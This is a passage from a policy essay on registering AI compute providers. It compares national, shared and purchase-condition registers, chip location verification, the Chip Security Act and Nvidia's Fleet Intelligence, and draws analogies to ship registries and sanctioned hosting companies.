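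How many providers would have to register depends on the minimum size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites 2023 estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. The 12 million TPP threshold in the new American rule on remote access corresponds to roughly 1 megawatt of H100s, so the number of sites above that threshold should fall between these two ranges. Many of these sites do no AI work and wouldn't need to register. Even 30,000 entries would be far fewer than the 6.1 million active entities on Britain's ownership register, so officials could examine many entries on the compute register individually.

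A much lower minimum would change this. One treaty proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary AI servers.

### A national register

A country could require every provider with chips on its territory to register. Malaysia's planned disclosure law would come close to this. A bill in the US Congress, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026, would require data centres to make public disclosures, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

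A host country can enforce a national register using its ordinary powers of inspection and punishment. But the countries that most need such a register are the least likely to create one. Even where one exists, officials in other countries may not be able to see it.

### A register shared among willing states

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes two linked records under an international body. In the first, chipmakers would report how many advanced chips they produce and who buys them. The second would track each finished chip by its serial number, recording its owners, location and declared use. Inspectors would compare the entries with factory logs, customs papers and cloud companies' purchases. The body could not punish a state, but its members could refuse export licences or close their markets to companies that filed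 false reports.

The main supporters of this kind of register are researchers and campaigners who want international limits on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found a register of chip locations in seven. The eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, includes a second record that would also hold locations. Only two of the eight include know-your-customer checks by compute providers, so most would give a regulator a better record of the chips than of the people who use them. Another proposal, *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, would have an international non-profit keep a register of AI chips and their owners.

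How complete a register must be depends on its purpose. Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to be able to halt the training of dangerous models, and a single large hidden cluster could defeat that aim. For export controls, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) argues that a check is worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, even if some people still get past it.

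Governments have moved a little further on sharing ownership records. In Seville in 2025, they promised to consider whether a global beneficial-ownership register would be feasible and useful, according to Open Ownership's *Considerations for creating a global register to support better international tax cooperation*. The EU already connects its members' company registers, with each country keeping its own format and translating the main terms into a common vocabulary. A shared compute register could work the same way, but it would have no information from a country that stayed out.

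### Registration as a condition of buying chips

A seller can refuse to supply a provider that won't register, whatever the provider's own government thinks. Lenders, cloud marketplaces and large customers could also demand a registration number. The United States is already building parts of this system, but not a single register that connects them. Since November 2026, chip exporters have had to keep evidence of the ownership checks that foreign data centres make on their customers.

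On 30 November Nvidia said it would also require specialised AI clouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets them prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. The tool is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, while Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say which chips the requirement covers. Nvidia also hasn't disclosed any penalty for providers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

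The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad have some mechanism for detecting diversion. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department a year to do this and lets it choose among methods that include site audits and electronic location checks. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the audits are only "periodic". If a provider can predict the date of an audit, it can borrow chips to fill the racks.

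Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the bill's backers won approval from the last senator they needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress must still pass the defence bill, and the President must sign it.

The Act has unusually broad support. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants every exported chip tagged, and the conservative Heritage Foundation also favours tracking. But the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips, though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*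 (2026). Nvidia didn't comment, but its announcement about Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easier to believe.

Other opponents would rather give BIS more money and staff than make American companies track chips. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* makes this argument. The two policies are compatible, because someone has to investigate when tracking shows a chip in the wrong place.

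### What a chip can reveal about its location

The main electronic method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the message, and the chip returns a reply signed with its own digital identity. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply in 4 milliseconds:

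300,000 km per second × 0.004 seconds ÷ 2 = 600 km

The chip must be within 600 km of Kuala Lumpur, which rules out mainland China. Someone who tampers with the connection can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that a delay only enlarges the area where the chip could be. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

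The check is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that Voltgrid News reports. Some sites in Johor and Singapore are closer together than that. The check could therefore show that Tern's chips hadn't gone to Shanghai, but not that they were in the hall Tern had declared.

A chip that is switched off or in a box can't respond, so the method would not have shown what happened to the unopened equipment at Megaspeed's data centre that worried American officials. A well-resourced opponent might also fake a chip's location, for example by extracting its digital identity and responding from another machine. Nvidia's tool runs on chips of the H100's generation, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool's signed proof of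 identity works only on the two newer generations.

Even a perfect location check would fill in only one part of a provider's entry, since it reveals neither the owner nor the customer. Andrew Lohn, a CSET researcher, nevertheless thinks some burden on chip designers is probably worthwhile because the chips are so valuable, as he told a US commission in his 2026 testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of controls built into chips, is more cautious, calling the technology as a whole feasible in principle but "unevenly mature".

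### How the designs handle four difficult cases

Suppose an honest provider runs 2,000 H100s in a country that has no national register and doesn't require it to disclose anything. The provider could join a shared register only if the rules let companies sign up without their government. It might want to, because lenders have started asking what chips a provider has and who rents them, and it could answer them all with one verified entry. A purchase condition would apply to the provider the next time it ordered chips. But sellers might distrust every provider in that country and ignore even a verified entry.

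Suppose Mr B owns a compute provider, but Ms A declares that she does. Officials can expose the lie by comparing the national register with bank files, but in a lax state they probably won't. A shared register can show that a provider has named different owners in different countries, but it won't reveal the lie if the provider names Ms A everywhere.

A purchase condition lets the seller ask again before every order. Avellar recommends software that searches company filings and other public information for hidden links to restricted companies, but says it can't be used for continuous monitoring after the sale. The software would also be of little use against a nominee with no other recorded connections.

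An insider may be more useful than any of these checks. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines BIS collects because of their information. If BIS collected $50 million, a bookkeeper who revealed Mr B's role could receive at least $5 million.

A state may keep an excellent national register but refuse to let foreign officials read it. A register shared between countries would then lack that state's entries. Members could respond with extra checks on chips going there, and could estimate the number of chips from their own export records. Requiring providers to supply the information as a condition of buying chips works better, because it comes directly from them. The state could still forbid its companies to send customer data abroad or refuse entry to foreign inspectors. Sellers would then have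 to give up the market or accept incomplete entries.

A provider might get chips from outside the controlled supply, by buying Chinese-made chips, smuggled ones or second-hand ones from a dealer who doesn't check buyers. A purchase condition fails in these cases because the seller doesn't enforce it. A shared register would cover Chinese-made chips only if China or the host country joined. A national law can cover every AI chip in the country, whoever made it, though Malaysia's planned law will not.

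Larger sites are more likely to be noticed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. One with 1,000 can use the kind of cooling found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 can fit in a shipping container. Deliberate concealment would make sites of any size harder to find.

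| Case | What a register catches | What it misses | Second source that would expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest provider in a lax state | Owners, sites and customers, if it registers to buy chips | Chips it bought before registration began; changes it forgets to report | Suppliers' sales records; a chip location check |
| False declaration of owners | Different answers in different countries | A nominee who appears consistently everywhere | Bank records of who funds the provider and takes its profits |
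| State that refuses to share | Chips that foreign sellers report sending there | Later resales; who uses the chips | Exporting countries' customs data; a chip location check |
| Chips from outside the controlled supply | Sites that providers declare under a law covering all chips | Any site whose provider stays silent | Power use or satellite images for large sites; site visits or informants for small ones |

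The purchase condition therefore does best where local rules are lax, as long as the provider needs new chips from a cooperating seller. It also starts with fairly good information about who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. It attributed 1.12 million of the 4.5 million chips it couldn't trace to a named company to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Registration would probably add most by recording where the chips are and who is behind the smaller companies.

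### How ports dealt with lax ship registries

Governments faced a similar problem with ships. The country that registers a ship, called its flag state, is responsible for enforcing safety rules on board. Open registries such as Liberia's and Panama's accept ships with foreign owners and earn fees from them. An owner who disliked one registry's inspections could move to another without changing the ship's route, so registries had a reason to be lenient. The open registries of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now have more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage.

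In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors share their results and choose which ships to inspect partly by flag and past record. They can hold a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. They also publish each flag's record. A bad record means more inspections for every ship under that flag, so a registry's leniency burdens the shipowners who use it.

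The Paris Memorandum's figures suggest this worked. About 9.5% of inspections led to detention in 2000, but under 5% did in 2005. Some of the improvement may have come from newer ships, or from the worst ships avoiding Europe. But Liberia and the Marshall Islands made the group's "white list" of flags with good records, so open registries could evidently improve when ports put pressure on their customers.

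If providers had to register before buying chips, chip sellers could serve as a checkpoint, as ports do for ships. A provider's home country may have lax rules, but the provider would still need chips from a country with stricter ones. This check would be weaker than port inspection because ships return to port throughout their working lives, while a data centre can buy its chips once and run them for years. Regulators would need other occasions to check, such as new orders, spare parts, software updates and loan renewals.

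A data centre can't sail away from its host government, so a national register is easier to enforce than a flag state's rules for ships. But a ship has to visit foreign ports, where stricter governments can inspect it. A data centre can serve customers anywhere without entering those governments' territory. An American official, for example, needs Malaysia's permission to enter a data centre in Johor. States could forbid their own companies to rent from unregistered providers. This would stop a bank or a carmaker, but not a developer who is trying to avoid attention.

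### A sanctioned hosting company under a new name

Web hosting companies rent out servers, as compute providers do, and some have stayed in business after sanctions by using other companies. On 1 July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a hosting company in St Petersburg, and a British affiliate. It accused Aeza of serving ransomware gangs and other criminals. According to the Treasury, Aeza then used Hypercore, another company registered in Britain, to move its internet addresses. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November. The Treasury also sanctioned companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan that it linked to Aeza.

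A list of company names was therefore months out of date, and the business could keep serving its customers under another name. A compute register could work better if it tracked chips as well as companies. Suppose Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, sold its servers to a new company in the same data hall. If the register recorded the chips' serial numbers, the new owner's entry would show where the chips came from, and officials could ask who was behind the purchase.

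A web host can replace its equipment far more easily than a compute provider can, because ordinary web servers are cheap and run in almost any data center. But changes of company are easier for investigators to spot in web hosting, because websites need public internet addresses and outsiders can see when a block of addresses moves to another company. A compute provider can serve a few large customers over private connections, so a change of company may leave no public trace.

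### Cost and confidentiality

Site visits would probably be the largest expense for governments. Suppose 3,000 sites register, and two inspectors spend a week on each one every year, including travel and reports. If an inspector can do 40 such weeks a year:

3,000 × 2 ÷ 40 = 150 inspectors

With 30,000 sites, the same schedule would take 1,500 inspectors. Avellar thinks on-site inspections are too labour-intensive to be routine and would save them for risky exports, with location checks as a first filter. Remote video tours are cheaper but easier to fake. Independent auditors could do some of the inspections, though BIS has no system for accrediting them. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for all of BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects the agency would still be short of resources.

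Providers could afford some paperwork. The smallest provider above the 12 million TPP threshold would own about 758 H100s, worth nearly $23 million at an assumed $30,000 each. Compliance costs of $100,000 a year would be less than half a percent of that. A register that included providers with as few as 16 chips would be much harder to justify.

Customer lists are more sensitive, because a rival could use them to win business and a large order for chips can reveal that a company is about to train a new model. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make foreign customers, including governments, less willing to use American providers. A register could give different users access to different parts of the record, as Open Ownership proposes for ownership data. A chip seller might see only that a provider had registered and named its owners, while an investigator with legal authority could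 open the customer list. This would protect customers from competitors, but they would still have to trust the officials with access to the list.

### Security and power over the register

A complete register would show who holds the world's AI chips and where. Spies could use it to choose which data centres to hack, and an enemy could use it to choose targets in a war. Governments and companies have lost sensitive databases before. Lohn mentions the theft of US government personnel records and of Equifax's data on about half of all Americans. Connected national registers would limit the damage from one break-in, because no single database would hold everything, but they would be slower to search and each country would have to protect its own part.

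Private control creates another problem. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, so Nvidia learns more about customers that may also be considering competitors' chips. An independent body could hold the data instead, but it would need the technical skill to check chips it didn't make.

A purchase condition also gives great power to the few states that control chip supply. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through TSMC in Taiwan, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. This concentration makes the condition enforceable, and it would leave most countries subject to rules they had no part in writing.

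The United States also has a commercial interest, because American companies compete with the foreign providers that would have to register. An American register could give US officials access to those providers' customer lists. Applying the same duties to American providers would remove some of the unfairness, and an international body could decide who can see which records.

Countries may otherwise look for another supplier. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a government can accept being behind in AI more easily than being told it may not try, and that such limits breed resentment. If a government responds by buying Chinese chips, the purchase condition stops working in that country.

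Some governments also fear that whoever tracks a chip will later be able to switch it off. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act prohibits kill switches, but the wording it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring them. Al Ramiah and colleagues, by contrast, propose combining chip records with technical limits that could stop large training runs. A government asked to join a register would have good reason to seek a binding limit on how the register is used before handing over any serial numbers.
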